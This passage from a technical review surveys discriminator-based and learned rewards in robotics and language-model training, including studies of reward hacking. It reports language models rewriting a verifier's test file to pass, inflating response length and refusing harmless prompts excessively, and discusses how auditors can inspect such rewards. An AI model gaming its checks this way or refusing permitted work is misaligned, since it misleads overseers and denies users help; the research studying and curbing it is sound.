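Edited inputs raise a related difficulty. If neither the expert nor the policy has ever produced such an image, training does not determine D's output for it, and the test only shows how the network extrapolates. Further training will change the result if the policy later reaches similar states, so the test is more useful for someone who plans to freeze the discriminator than for someone who will keep training it. In either case, it makes sense to test several snapshots of the discriminator, each on expert, co-trained and untrained behaviour.

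### Comparing two fixed policies

The comparison stops moving if neither policy changes. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used this approach to study reward hacking in language models. They compared a model before and after training on a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. For each prompt, their own reward network received one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and learned to pick out the first. The best score for a response τ to a prompt x is

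R(x,τ) = log(π_after(τ|x) / π_before(τ|x)) + a constant for the prompt

This is a log density ratio, like a discriminator's logit. Both models answer the same prompts, so the score doesn't include differences in visited states, and it is unique up to the constant. It describes only what training changed, so it would not reward wordiness if both models were equally wordy.

In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and the original reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Models retrained on the reconstructed reward won 46–49% of comparisons with the original trained models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

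Beigi and colleagues then split the reconstructed reward into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the reward network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The reward network's last layer is linear, so the reward is approximately a weighted sum of these features. To find the features behind reward hacking, they looked for ones that contributed unusually strongly when bad responses received high rewards. They found 22 features behind excessive length and another 19 behind excessive refusals. With a language model's help, they labeled the length features as elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

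The combined contribution of these features separated hacked from normal responses with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple rules, such as one based on length, scored 0.58 to 0.79. When the researchers retrained the model with a penalty on the features, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. Unlike a saliency map, the retraining shows that the features affect behaviour.

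The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. The reward network is a kind of classifier, but no policy trains against it while it learns, so the results do not show that the same analysis would work on a co-trained discriminator.

### Constraining the policy instead

An engineer who can't tell what a reward encourages can still restrict what the policy does. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) adds a safety layer to a GAIL policy, with car driving as the main example. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the layer replaces it with a nearby safe one. An action counts as safe if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, for instance by emergency braking, whatever other drivers do within assumed physical limits.

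The layer can't check infinitely many actions, so it divides the possible accelerations into boxes and tests the centre of each. It uses a known limit on how quickly the danger can change between actions to determine whether the whole box is safe. The system stores its last safe emergency manoeuvre in case it finds no safe box at the next step.

If at least one action is safe at the start, the car stays safe for the whole planned period, no matter what the discriminator rewards. This guarantee requires:

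- a correct model of the car's dynamics;
- correct limits on what other drivers can do;
- a correct limit on how quickly the danger changes;
- a handwritten definition of danger that covers everything one wants to prevent.

Geiger and Straehle also proved that if the layer is included during training, the imitation error grows at most in proportion to the length T of the task, whereas adding the layer afterwards can make it grow with T². In their example, the layer forces a car onto the side strip to avoid a collision, and a policy trained without the layer has not learned how to get back onto the road.

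They tested the method on recordings of about 1,500 cars on a German highway. The table shows the version that fully meets the conditions of the guarantee, with the more flexible of two policy types:

| Method | Crashed or left the road | Average deviation from the real driver |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 11% | 0.44 |
| GAIL, safety layer added after training | 0% | 0.59 |
| GAIL, safety layer during training | 0% | 0.57 |

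The layer eliminated crashes but made the imitation somewhat worse, and training with it made little difference here. The test was also easier than real traffic. The other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the imitator did, and the researchers removed cars behind it and starting positions that were already unsafe.

The grid of boxes is practical for a car with two controls, steering and changing speed. The simulated humanoid has 17 torques, so dividing each into ten intervals would give 10^17 boxes to check at every time step. Danger is also harder to define for a walking robot, which may have to lose its balance briefly to take a step.

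## Can a robot's discriminator be reused for another policy?

An engineer can also limit a discriminator's influence by giving it only part of the reward. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, did this for simulated characters in animation. Their reward has two halves:

r = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

In adversarial motion priors (AMP), the task reward is a handwritten formula for what the character should achieve, such as reaching a target. The style reward is for how the character should move, and it comes from a discriminator that learns from recorded motion. This discriminator acts as a motion prior, which measures how natural a movement looks, whatever the task. If style is separate from the task, one discriminator should work for many policies.

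### A readable goal and a learned style

AMP's discriminator classifies pairs of successive states because motion capture records poses but not the torques that produced them. Its inputs describe the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angle and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. They include no information about the target. Without the velocities, a character that was supposed to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

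Training pushes the discriminator's score d towards 1 on recorded motion and towards −1 on the policy's motion. The style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (d − 1)²)

The best possible d is 2D − 1, where D is an ordinary discriminator's output, so the reward equals 1 − (1 − D)². This reward depends on the same density ratio as GAIL's. It is 0 for motion that never occurs in the recordings and 0.75 everywhere if the imitation is perfect. Because it is never negative, it favours long episodes, and on most tasks an episode ended when any part of the body except the feet touched the ground. This bias towards long episodes may explain one of AMP's failures, in which a character that should have learned a front flip only shuffled forwards to avoid falling.

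Because the task reward is separate from the discriminator, anyone can read the task formula and measure success at the task without looking at the discriminator. Training with a task reward can also lead the policy to combine recorded skills in new ways. In one test, the character had to punch a distant target. The recordings showed people walking or punching, but never one after the other. The policy still learned to walk up to the target and then punch it.

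The opaque style reward contains no goal, but it can still limit which goals the policy can reach. In another test, the character had to move at a commanded speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, it changed gait to suit the speed and scored 0.90 out of 1 on the task. With the same task formula but recordings of walking only, it never ran, even when the command required it, and scored 0.46.

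### One discriminator for each skill

By 2026 the method had spread from animation to robots. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls motion priors a central component of humanoid reinforcement learning. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) lists humanoids that play soccer and badminton with the help of adversarial priors.

Varied recordings make a single discriminator less useful. If it has learned from both dribbling and shooting, it can give a good shooting motion a high score while the robot is supposed to dribble. In *SkillX*, Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate discriminator for each soccer skill of the Noetix E1, a humanoid robot. A single policy learns all the skills, and a command tells it which skill to use and selects the discriminator. While the command changes from one skill to another,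 the style reward is a weighted average of the two discriminators' rewards, and neither discriminator trains on the mixed movements.

In simulation, the robot had to trap a ball, dribble it through three points and shoot. The full method succeeded in 81.7% of attempts, compared with 27.4% for standard AMP with a shared discriminator. The separate discriminators explain little of this gap, because the success rate without them was still 79.3%. Removing the separate value estimates for each skill lowered the full method's success rate to 65.0%, and removing a training schedule that gradually shortened the time between commands lowered it to 30.4%. The discriminators mattered more when the robot only had to dribble and shoot, where removing them lowered the success rate from 88.0% to 79.5%. On the real robot, the full method succeeded in 29 of 40 trials and AMP in 2.

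*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two discriminators for the Unitree G1, another humanoid. One covers getting up after a fall, and the other covers walking and running and also receives the commanded speed. Three recorded clips were enough to train both. With a single policy, the real robot got up from its front and its back, then walked and ran. The paper reports no comparison with a shared discriminator, so the benefit of using two is unknown.

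A one-line rule selects the discriminator that scores each step. It selects the recovery discriminator if |g + 1| > 0.6, where g is the vertical component of the gravity direction in the robot's body frame, and g = −1 when the robot is upright. Lu and colleagues say that this corresponds to a tilt of about 37 degrees, but g is minus the cosine of the tilt, so the rule switches at about 66 degrees. Readers can find this error with simple arithmetic because the rule is explicit, which they couldn't do if a neural network made the choice.

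Mo and colleagues kept a single discriminator and added a small network that adjusts its score to the situation. The network gives more weight to recordings resembling movements that earned an unusually high return in similar situations. This improved task scores on all five simulated tasks they tried. But the adjustment is learned from the policy's own experience, which ties the style reward more closely to one policy and one task.

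### What happens when the discriminator is frozen

Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for every policy. They thought reuse should be possible in principle, but warned that a discriminator might depend on the task because it learns from a policy performing that task.

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, tested reuse under easy conditions by training a policy and a discriminator together, freezing the discriminator, and using it to train a new policy on the same task. Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test, using a discriminator from a steering task to train a policy for reaching a goal, and vice versa. They measured style with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of motion data. On their scale, 1 is the distance between two separate sets of recordings.

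| Test | Co-trained discriminator | Frozen discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Same task: motion classified as the right style (12 styles) | 96.2% | 20.5% |
| Same clip: average position error (6 clips) | 4.6 cm | 24.6 cm |
| Goal reaching: Fréchet distance | 1.91 | 316 |
| Steering: Fréchet distance | 2.24 | 253 |

Policies trained without a style reward had Fréchet distances of 233 and 193. Policies trained with the frozen discriminators did no better, but their results varied too much between runs to show that they did worse.

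A policy trained with a frozen discriminator can succeed at the task without reproducing the style. For AeroPlane, a style in which the character spreads its arms, such policies scored 0.871 on the task, compared with 0.867 for co-training, but a separate classifier almost never detected the style. Mu and colleagues also saw the frozen discriminator's accuracy fall during training, as the new policy learned unnatural movements that the discriminator classified as recorded ones. The damage depends on the motion. The position error rose from 2.8 to 4.4 centimetres for a walk, but from 4 to 42 centimetres for a cartwheel.

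As with the AIRL rewards in the maze, the new policy starts far from the behaviour that the discriminator learned to score. Updating the discriminator during the new training solves this problem but requires the recordings. Without them, the best discriminator outputs −1 for everything, so the style reward is 0 whatever the policy does. The engineer needs the whole data set to keep the whole range of styles. AMP also uses the recordings to choose the poses in which training episodes start.

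### A model of the motion data alone

Mu, Peng and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a diffusion model, the score-matching motion prior (SMP), which is trained without data from any policy. They added random noise to ten-frame windows of recorded motion, trained the model to predict that noise, and then froze it.

During policy training, the system adds noise to the character's last ten frames, and the network tries to predict that noise. The style reward is

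exp(−w × average squared error of the prediction)

where w is a constant. The network separates noise from motion well if the motion resembles the recordings. If the motion is unnatural, the prediction is worse and the reward is lower. The system averages the error over three noise levels. Heavy noise gives useful guidance even when the motion is far from any recording, but it hides details. Light noise preserves the details but reacts strongly to small jitters.

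One network learned 100 styles from 20 hours of recordings, and a label selects the style. SMP averaged 96.2% on the 12 styles in the table and 4.6 centimetres on the six clips, the same as co-trained AMP. AMP needed a separate discriminator for each style, but it was much better at skipping, where the classifier recognised 98.5% of its motion and only 64.6% of SMP's. SMP could also combine styles without new recordings, such as the arms of AeroPlane with the legs of a high-knees walk. It generates its own starting poses, so the recordings are not needed after the network is trained.

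Another SMP network, trained only on running, was reused for steering, reaching a location and dodging a ball. At dodging, policies trained with it scored 0.733, compared with 0.233 for AMP and 0.277 without a style reward. AMP also scored lower on steering than policies trained without a style reward, at 0.634 compared with 0.901. Cheng and colleagues found no such conflict between the style reward and the task in their own steering experiment, so it may depend on the set-up.

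Training one policy took longer with SMP's reusable network (11.5 hours) than with AMP (6.2 hours), partly because the SMP network covers 100 styles and AMP's discriminator covers only one. The finished policies run equally fast because neither needs the style reward, and Mu and colleagues ran theirs on a real G1. The scale of SMP's reward can still shift during training, even though the network stays the same, because the system divides each error by its running average.

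### What an explicit reference makes easy to diagnose

SMP's reward is easier to reuse than a discriminator's but no easier to interpret, because it is still a single number from a network with about 3 million parameters. An older kind of reward can be read term by term. At each moment, it adds up the differences in joint angles, velocities, and hand and foot positions between the robot and the matching frame of a recorded clip. In *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) call such rewards feature-based and compare them with adversarial ones.

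If a robot's kick looks wrong, an engineer using a feature-based reward can see which joint is off, by how much and when, but can't learn this from a discriminator's low score. Feature-based rewards are also good at reproducing details. In the original AMP experiments, a tracking reward of this kind gave a smaller error than AMP on 18 of 20 motions. For a backflip, the error was 7.6 centimetres with tracking and 15.0 with AMP. Mu and colleagues got the opposite result on average, 7.0 centimetres with tracking and 4.6 with AMP, but they had switched off the rule that ends an episode when the character strays too far from the clip.

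The disadvantage is that a person or planning program has to choose the right clip and align it in time. Li and colleagues point out that the early version treated each clip as a separate goal, which made the transitions between clips abrupt. A policy that must follow a clip frame by frame also can't easily depart from it when the task requires something else. An adversarial reward scores short stretches of two to eight frames against all the recordings at once. It needs no alignment, works with large, unsorted collections and lets the policy move smoothly from one behaviour to another. But the engineer has to deal with saturation and with mode collapse, in which the policy repeats a few movements that the discriminator classifies as real and ignores the rest.

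Li and colleagues recommend choosing a method by what the task needs most, such as precision or variety. They also describe newer feature-based methods that give the policy a compact code for each motion, which makes transitions smoother. Most of these methods still track a full trajectory, so the problem of departing from it remains.

### A reference made from the robot's own motion

The flow-matching motion prior of Cheng and colleagues, FMP, has an explicit reference but needs no chosen clip. It uses a frozen network with about 0.7 million parameters, trained on recorded motion by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. At each control step, the system takes the robot's last ten frames, a fifth of a second, and blends them with noise:

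blend = τ × robot's motion + (1 − τ) × noise

The network then turns the blend back into clean motion in four small steps. The result resembles what the robot was doing but is closer to the recordings, and it serves as the reference. The reward falls as the robot's motion differs more from it:

exp(−κ × Σ w × e / ē)

The sum covers six groups of measurements, such as joint angles and pelvis speed. For each group, e is the squared difference from the reference and w is a weight. The constant κ sets how strict the reward is, and ē is an average error that the system stops updating early in training.

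An engineer can play the reference as an animation, see which group of measurements lowers the robot's reward most, and leave parts of the body out of the reward. Cheng and colleagues tested the last option on 14 walking styles. With a reward for the legs and feet only, the lower body stayed almost as close to the recordings as with the full reward, at a Fréchet distance of 9.0 instead of 6.3. The upper body's distance rose from 16.7 to 735. The policies reached all their goals with either reward, and the network needed no retraining.

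Being readable did not make FMP the best imitator. With one frozen network for both tasks, it had Fréchet distances of 5.42 on goal reaching and 4.04 on steering. SMP was about level with it, and co-trained AMP was clearly better than both. Tennis gave a more mixed picture. Cheng and colleagues trained the priors on 500 strokes reconstructed from video and told them where, when and in which direction the robot should hit the ball:

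| Style reward | Balls struck | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 311 |
| AMP | 59% | 5.6 |
| SMP | 80% | 17.9 |
| FMP | 81% | 14.5 |

AMP's strokes looked most like the recordings, but it missed more balls. Without the information about the hit, all three priors struck at most 7% of balls, because the task reward covers only the moments around contact, not the backswing. Adding the information solved the problem by putting part of the task into the learned half of the reward, so someone who reads only the task formula would no longer know everything the robot learned to aim for.

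All of FMP's policies worked on a real G1 without further training. But the frozen network's reference is meaningless outside the range of the recordings, so in a box-carrying task Cheng and colleagues ended any episode in which the robot left that range. A person can also see the reference without knowing why the network produced it.

Inspecting the reference can reveal some faults before anyone trains a policy. Cheng and colleagues fed the network forehand strokes together with a command for a backhand, and checked which stroke the reference showed. It showed a backhand when τ was small and a forehand when τ was large. The trained policies followed the same pattern, playing both strokes fairly evenly at τ = 0.2, while most used mainly the forehand at τ = 0.8. But the same inspection was misleading about the number of steps from blend to reference. With more steps, the reference tended to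 keep the robot's own stroke, yet the trained policies played the two strokes more evenly.

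## What happens when a discriminator rewards a language model?

A discriminator for a language model usually scores a whole response, whereas a motion prior scores a fraction of a second of movement. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. Demonstrations are responses written by people or by a stronger model. The discriminator is usually a second language model with an extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number.

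Some complications from robotics disappear with language models. Each episode lasts one step, and the expert and policy answer the same prompts, so the discriminator's logit has no term for differences in which states they visit. The policy also gets one score per response, so it doesn't collect more reward by continuing. But the discriminator is far harder to interpret, because most of the discriminators in this section have billions of weights, while Ho and Ermon's for Humanoid had about 50,000.

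### Imitating a chatbot from its text

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to their models often reveal only the text, not the probabilities behind it. In that case, researchers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses, which is behavioural cloning. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, proposed an adversarial alternative called generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

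They collected responses from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The discriminator sees the teacher's response y_T and the student's response y_S to the same prompt x, and minimises

−log σ(d(x, y_T) − d(x, y_S))

Here d is the discriminator's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. The discriminator therefore only has to rank the teacher's response above the student's.

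The student learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It writes eight responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the advantages, so the constants that determined whether agents in the grid worlds finished their tasks have no effect here.

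Before adversarial training starts, the student clones the teacher for one pass through the data while the discriminator trains on the student's responses. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly worse than with cloning alone. The paired loss also helped the 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 48.9 with it and 47.9 with an ordinary classification loss. Using a discriminator larger than the student brought no improvement.

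GPT-4o rated the responses against its own reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equally good. On held-out prompts from the same collection, the teacher scored 51.7 and its responses averaged 329 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Student (billions of parameters) | Before | Cloning | GAD | Length, cloning | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
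| Qwen2.5 (7) | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

On three other sets of prompts, cloning often helped little or hurt, while GAD improved every student. The largest student slightly outscored its teacher. But the GAD students wrote 13–33% more than the teacher, and GPT-4o's instructions included level of detail among the qualities to rate, so length may account for part of the gain. Human annotators also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing.

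### A frozen discriminator against a co-trained one

Ye, Dong and colleagues also tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, then froze it and trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes. Next, they froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps and showed no sign of reward hacking.

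The frozen discriminator had been trained on responses from the teacher and only one version of the student, which presumably wrote few responses of 1,300 tokens. Its training therefore did little to determine how it would score responses that long. Cloned students write slightly less than the teacher, so the discriminator may have learned that longer responses are more typical of the teacher. That would be correct at around 320 tokens but badly wrong at 1,300. A co-trained discriminator soon gets such long responses as training examples and learns to give them lower scores.

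This is a single comparison, and length is an easy symptom to spot. The set-up also differs from the robot experiments, where engineers froze a discriminator after co-training and used it to train a new policy. The frozen discriminator here had never trained against a student optimized to raise its score. The result is good evidence for updating the discriminator during training, but it does not show whether GAD's final discriminator could train a second student.

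Human judgement also affected the scores in the table. For each student, Ye, Dong and colleagues chose the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose response length they considered acceptable.

### The reward depends on which mistakes it has seen

With the paired loss, the best possible score is the logarithm of a density ratio plus a constant for each prompt:

d(x, y) = log(teacher's probability of y / negatives' probability of y) + constant

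The negatives are the responses that the discriminator learns to rank below the teacher's. GAD takes them all from the current student, so the best score changes whenever the student does. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learned only from its newest responses, and the batches stayed the same size.

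In one example, a prompt has two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the current student gives it 20% of the time. If all the negatives come from the current student, the best discriminator scores A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. If the pool contains equal numbers of A and B and supplies half of the negatives, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The discriminator still ranks A above B, but its reward depends less on any one version of the student.

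The pool also introduces an error. Suppose the student now matches the teacher exactly, but the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. The gap should be zero, but it is 0.77, which pushes the student to give A more often than the teacher does. The error doesn't last long because the pool covers only about 16 training steps. For the same reason, the pool doesn't protect against a mistake that the student stopped making 20 steps ago and may make again.

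Ma and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and had three judge models rate them on four sets of prompts. The pool beat GAD in all 24 comparisons, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. GAD itself did less well than in the original results. With the Qwen student, its average lead over cloning was 0.5 points under one judge, 0.1 under another and 1.9 under the third.

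In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool. At those points, it ranked the student above the teacher more often than not. Accuracy averaged about 90% with either method, so the student was easy to tell from the teacher for most of training.

The pool changed the reward itself as well as its stability. Ma and colleagues had the final discriminators from both methods score the same responses, eight for each of 128 new prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.803, roughly what one would get if each of the eight responses moved by one or two places in the ranking. Both discriminators had the same starting point and the same teacher responses, yet someone inspecting them to learn which responses the training favoured would get somewhat different answers.

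### When the scores are too close to rank

The paired loss compares the student with the teacher, but GRPO compares the student's responses with one another. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that these two comparisons conflict. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's eight responses average 0. If all eight score 0, the discriminator's loss is 0.13. If four score −1 and four score +1, the loss rises to 0.18. For a given average, the loss is lowest when the discriminator gives all the student's responses the same score.

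GRPO then magnifies whatever differences remain, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Eight scores that differ only by noise in the second decimal place produce advantages as large as eight clearly different scores do. Cui and colleagues recorded every group in a GAD run of 1,500 steps. In about 8.5% of the groups, the spread of scores within the group was less than 0.15 times the spread of all scores at that step, and this share hardly changed during training. In another test, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

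The first part of their remedy is a penalty on the discriminator that pulls the sorted scores in each group towards the spacing of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second part standardises the scores and raises their magnitudes to the power 1.5, keeping their signs, which widens the gaps between clearly different responses. The share of flat groups fell to at most 1.9%, and each of these contained eight identical responses. When they added noise equal to 10% of the spread, the top response stayed first in 91% of groups, compared with 80% for GAD.

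Response quality also improved. On the chatbot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score rose from 48.4 to 50.2, close to the teacher's 51.2. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student had scored lower with GAD (42.6) than with cloning (43.0), and the remedy raised its score to 44.7. Both parts of the remedy seem necessary, because the penalty alone lowered the Qwen student's score to 47.5 after one pass of adversarial training.

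However, the penalty makes the scores less accurate. If eight different responses are equally typical of the teacher relative to the student, their density ratios are equal and their scores should be too, but the penalty spreads the scores out anyway. Spreading the scores helps the policy here, whereas in the Ant experiments of Luo and colleagues, a penalty that flattened the discriminator's scores helped. In both cases, the scores that train the policy best are not the ones that describe the expert most accurately.

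### Learning to reason without an answer key

Developers usually use a verifier, a program that checks the final answer, to train language models to reason. Many tasks have no verifier but plenty of good examples. Cloning suits these tasks poorly because the examples show the answer without the reasoning behind it. Computing how likely the model is to give the expert's answer would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. An adversarial method avoids this sum because it only needs to compare finished answers.

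*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both policy and discriminator. The discriminator reads the question and, in random order, the expert's answer and the policy's answer. It reasons in writing, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and about 0.5 for a tie. The policy receives 1 if the discriminator picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie.

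The method was tested on an arithmetic puzzle (combine four numbers to make 24), general mathematics problems, and poetry writing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 judged better than the expert's.

| Task (billions of parameters) | Cloning | Best other method without a verifier | Adversarial | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
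| Arithmetic puzzle (1.5) | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics (7) | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems (7) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | None exists |

The method depended on a store of all the policy's past answers, which supplied half of the discriminator's comparisons. Without the store, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to each one after the discriminator had lost the ability to detect it. After about 300 steps, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely, and eventually the discriminator rated every comparison a tie, which left the policy nothing to learn from. On the mathematics problems, accuracy for the model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with cloning.

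The final discriminator was still useful. Cai and colleagues had the trained 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each mathematics problem, then used the discriminator to pick one in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. This works for the same reason that filtering generated images does. But the discriminator was judging answers from the policy it had trained with, so the result isn't evidence that it could train a different policy.

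This discriminator also outputs written explanations of its decisions, but Cai and colleagues don't think these solve the problem of opacity. They found it hard to extract a short, stable set of criteria from the explanations, and they note that the discriminator may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

### Guarding another reward

A discriminator can also restrain a policy that is exploiting some other reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplied two signals:

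reward = (1 if the answer passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D

An answer therefore has to be correct before its resemblance to the demonstrations counts. Using D itself as the reward matters because, with log D, a correct answer would receive a negative reward and a wrong one would receive 0, so the policy would get more reward by answering incorrectly.

The hardest test was a puzzle with a flawed verifier. The model had to return two files, its solution and an unchanged file of tests, but the verifier ran whichever tests the model returned, so the model could pass by rewriting them. With the verifier alone, the model learned to do this in more than 96% of its answers, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and the share of truly correct answers rose from 20% to 60%.

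Around step 30 the model started rewriting tests, and it did so more and more often before the rate fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise the trick once it had become common. Adding the discriminator's and verifier's signals instead of multiplying them worked worse on this task, because a rewritten test still earned the verifier's full point.

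The demonstrations were imperfect too, since the model that wrote them had rewritten the tests in 10% of cases. This should limit the protection. If the policy cheats 1% of the time and nothing else distinguishes the two sets of answers, cheating is ten times as common in the demonstrations, so the best discriminator gives a cheating answer D = 0.91 and an honest one 0.48. The reward would then favour cheating until the policy did it at least as often as the demonstrations. The measured rate of 1% is lower than this predicts, perhaps because the policy's version of the trick looked different or because the policy had stopped producing it.

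On two other tasks, the aim was to preserve a human style:

- **Fixing bugs.** Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with changes about as small as those human programmers make. A model trained on the verifier alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program.
- **Writing stories.** The share of wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, with a language model as judge. Training on a judge's verdict alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

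When the story discriminator received the stories themselves, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues therefore had another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summary. As the next section describes, length can mislead even a discriminator with just eight readable features.

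*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator in the same way, on a much smaller scale, to train a policy that plays chords to a live melody without access to the next note. The main reward measures how well the chords fit the melody, and the policy exploited it by repeating a few safe chords. The remedy was a discriminator that receives only the chords and compares them with those in real songs. In the table, harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

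| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.37 | 29.5 |
| Reward for fit, no discriminator | 0.48 | 20.8 |
| Reward for fit, with discriminator | 0.50 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.73 | 27.9 |

Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They rated it higher than an older one for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. The older system had learned from less data and without a bonus for randomness, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

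The discriminator could not replace handwritten rules. The full reward included penalties for invalid output, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord too often. When Wu and colleagues removed all four penalties, the policy produced chord sequences that broke the basic format, even though no real song in the data does so. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output made the chords usable again. One possible reason is that the discriminator was updated too rarely. After a warm-up with 40 updates at fixed intervals, the researchers updated it only when the policy was fooling it well, to keep it from overpowering the policy. This added 27 updates in the main run, so the discriminator received 67 in total, compared with 1,000 for the policy.

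### Hard to exploit and hard to audit

These experiments support using the opaque reward as a training signal. An exploit raises the policy's reward only until the discriminator learns to recognise it, whereas a frozen discriminator keeps rewarding it. Nobody had to foresee the 1,300-token responses or describe what a rewritten test looks like. However, this protection requires the discriminator to be updated often enough, to retain what it learned about old exploits, and to receive the part of the output where the exploit occurs. In Cai's and Damani's experiments, it received the answers but not the reasoning, so it could not penalise anything that appeared only in the reasoning.

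The discriminator also can't learn from an exploit until it has occurred. That is tolerable when a model rewrites a test file during training, but would be much less so if a rare action did serious damage the first time. All of these language models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and much more capable models may find exploits that a discriminator of similar ability misses.

Because of the same adaptation, an auditor has no fixed objective to examine. The student in GAD, like Ho and Ermon's Humanoid policy, learns from well over a thousand successive versions of the discriminator, and the last version may show little of what the earlier ones rewarded. In the puzzle with the flawed verifier, for example, an auditor with only the final discriminator would have no record that around step 30 the reward had favoured rewriting the tests.

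A frozen reward does not change while someone inspects it, but this helps less than it seems to. An auditor who had tested the frozen discriminator of Ye, Dong and colleagues on responses from the teacher and the cloned student might well have approved it, because the responses that exposed its flaw did not exist until the student had trained on its rewards for 300 steps.

An auditor of a co-trained system can still check the parts that don't change, such as the demonstrations, the verifier, the handwritten penalties and the choice of what the discriminator sees. Checking the rest would require the developers to save versions of the discriminator during training, along with the responses each one scored. They also need a measure of success that isn't part of the reward. Damani and colleagues could count the rewritten tests only because they had kept the original test file and ran every solution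 against it.

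## Can the learned reward be made readable from the start?

A designer can also make the reward readable from the start by keeping the classification task but restricting the classifier to a form people can read. PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations) uses a short formula over named features of a language model's responses, and GRACE (Generating Rewards As CodE) uses a Python program.

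### A formula with 45 numbers

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal introduced PARED in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Its discriminator is a logistic regression:

D = σ(w·P(z) + b)

Here z lists eight features of a response. P(z) contains those features, their squares and the product of every pair, which makes 44 entries. The list w holds one weight for each entry, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The policy's reward is log D. The discriminator therefore has 45 adjustable numbers, compared with 49,601 in Ho and Ermon's discriminator for Humanoid. These are the features:

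| Feature | Source |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A score from 1 to 10 by the language model Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), divided by 10 |
| Harmlessness | A second score by the same model, divided by 10 |
| Five topic shares | A statistical model that sorts the words of a response into five topics |
| Length | Number of tokens divided by 2,048 |

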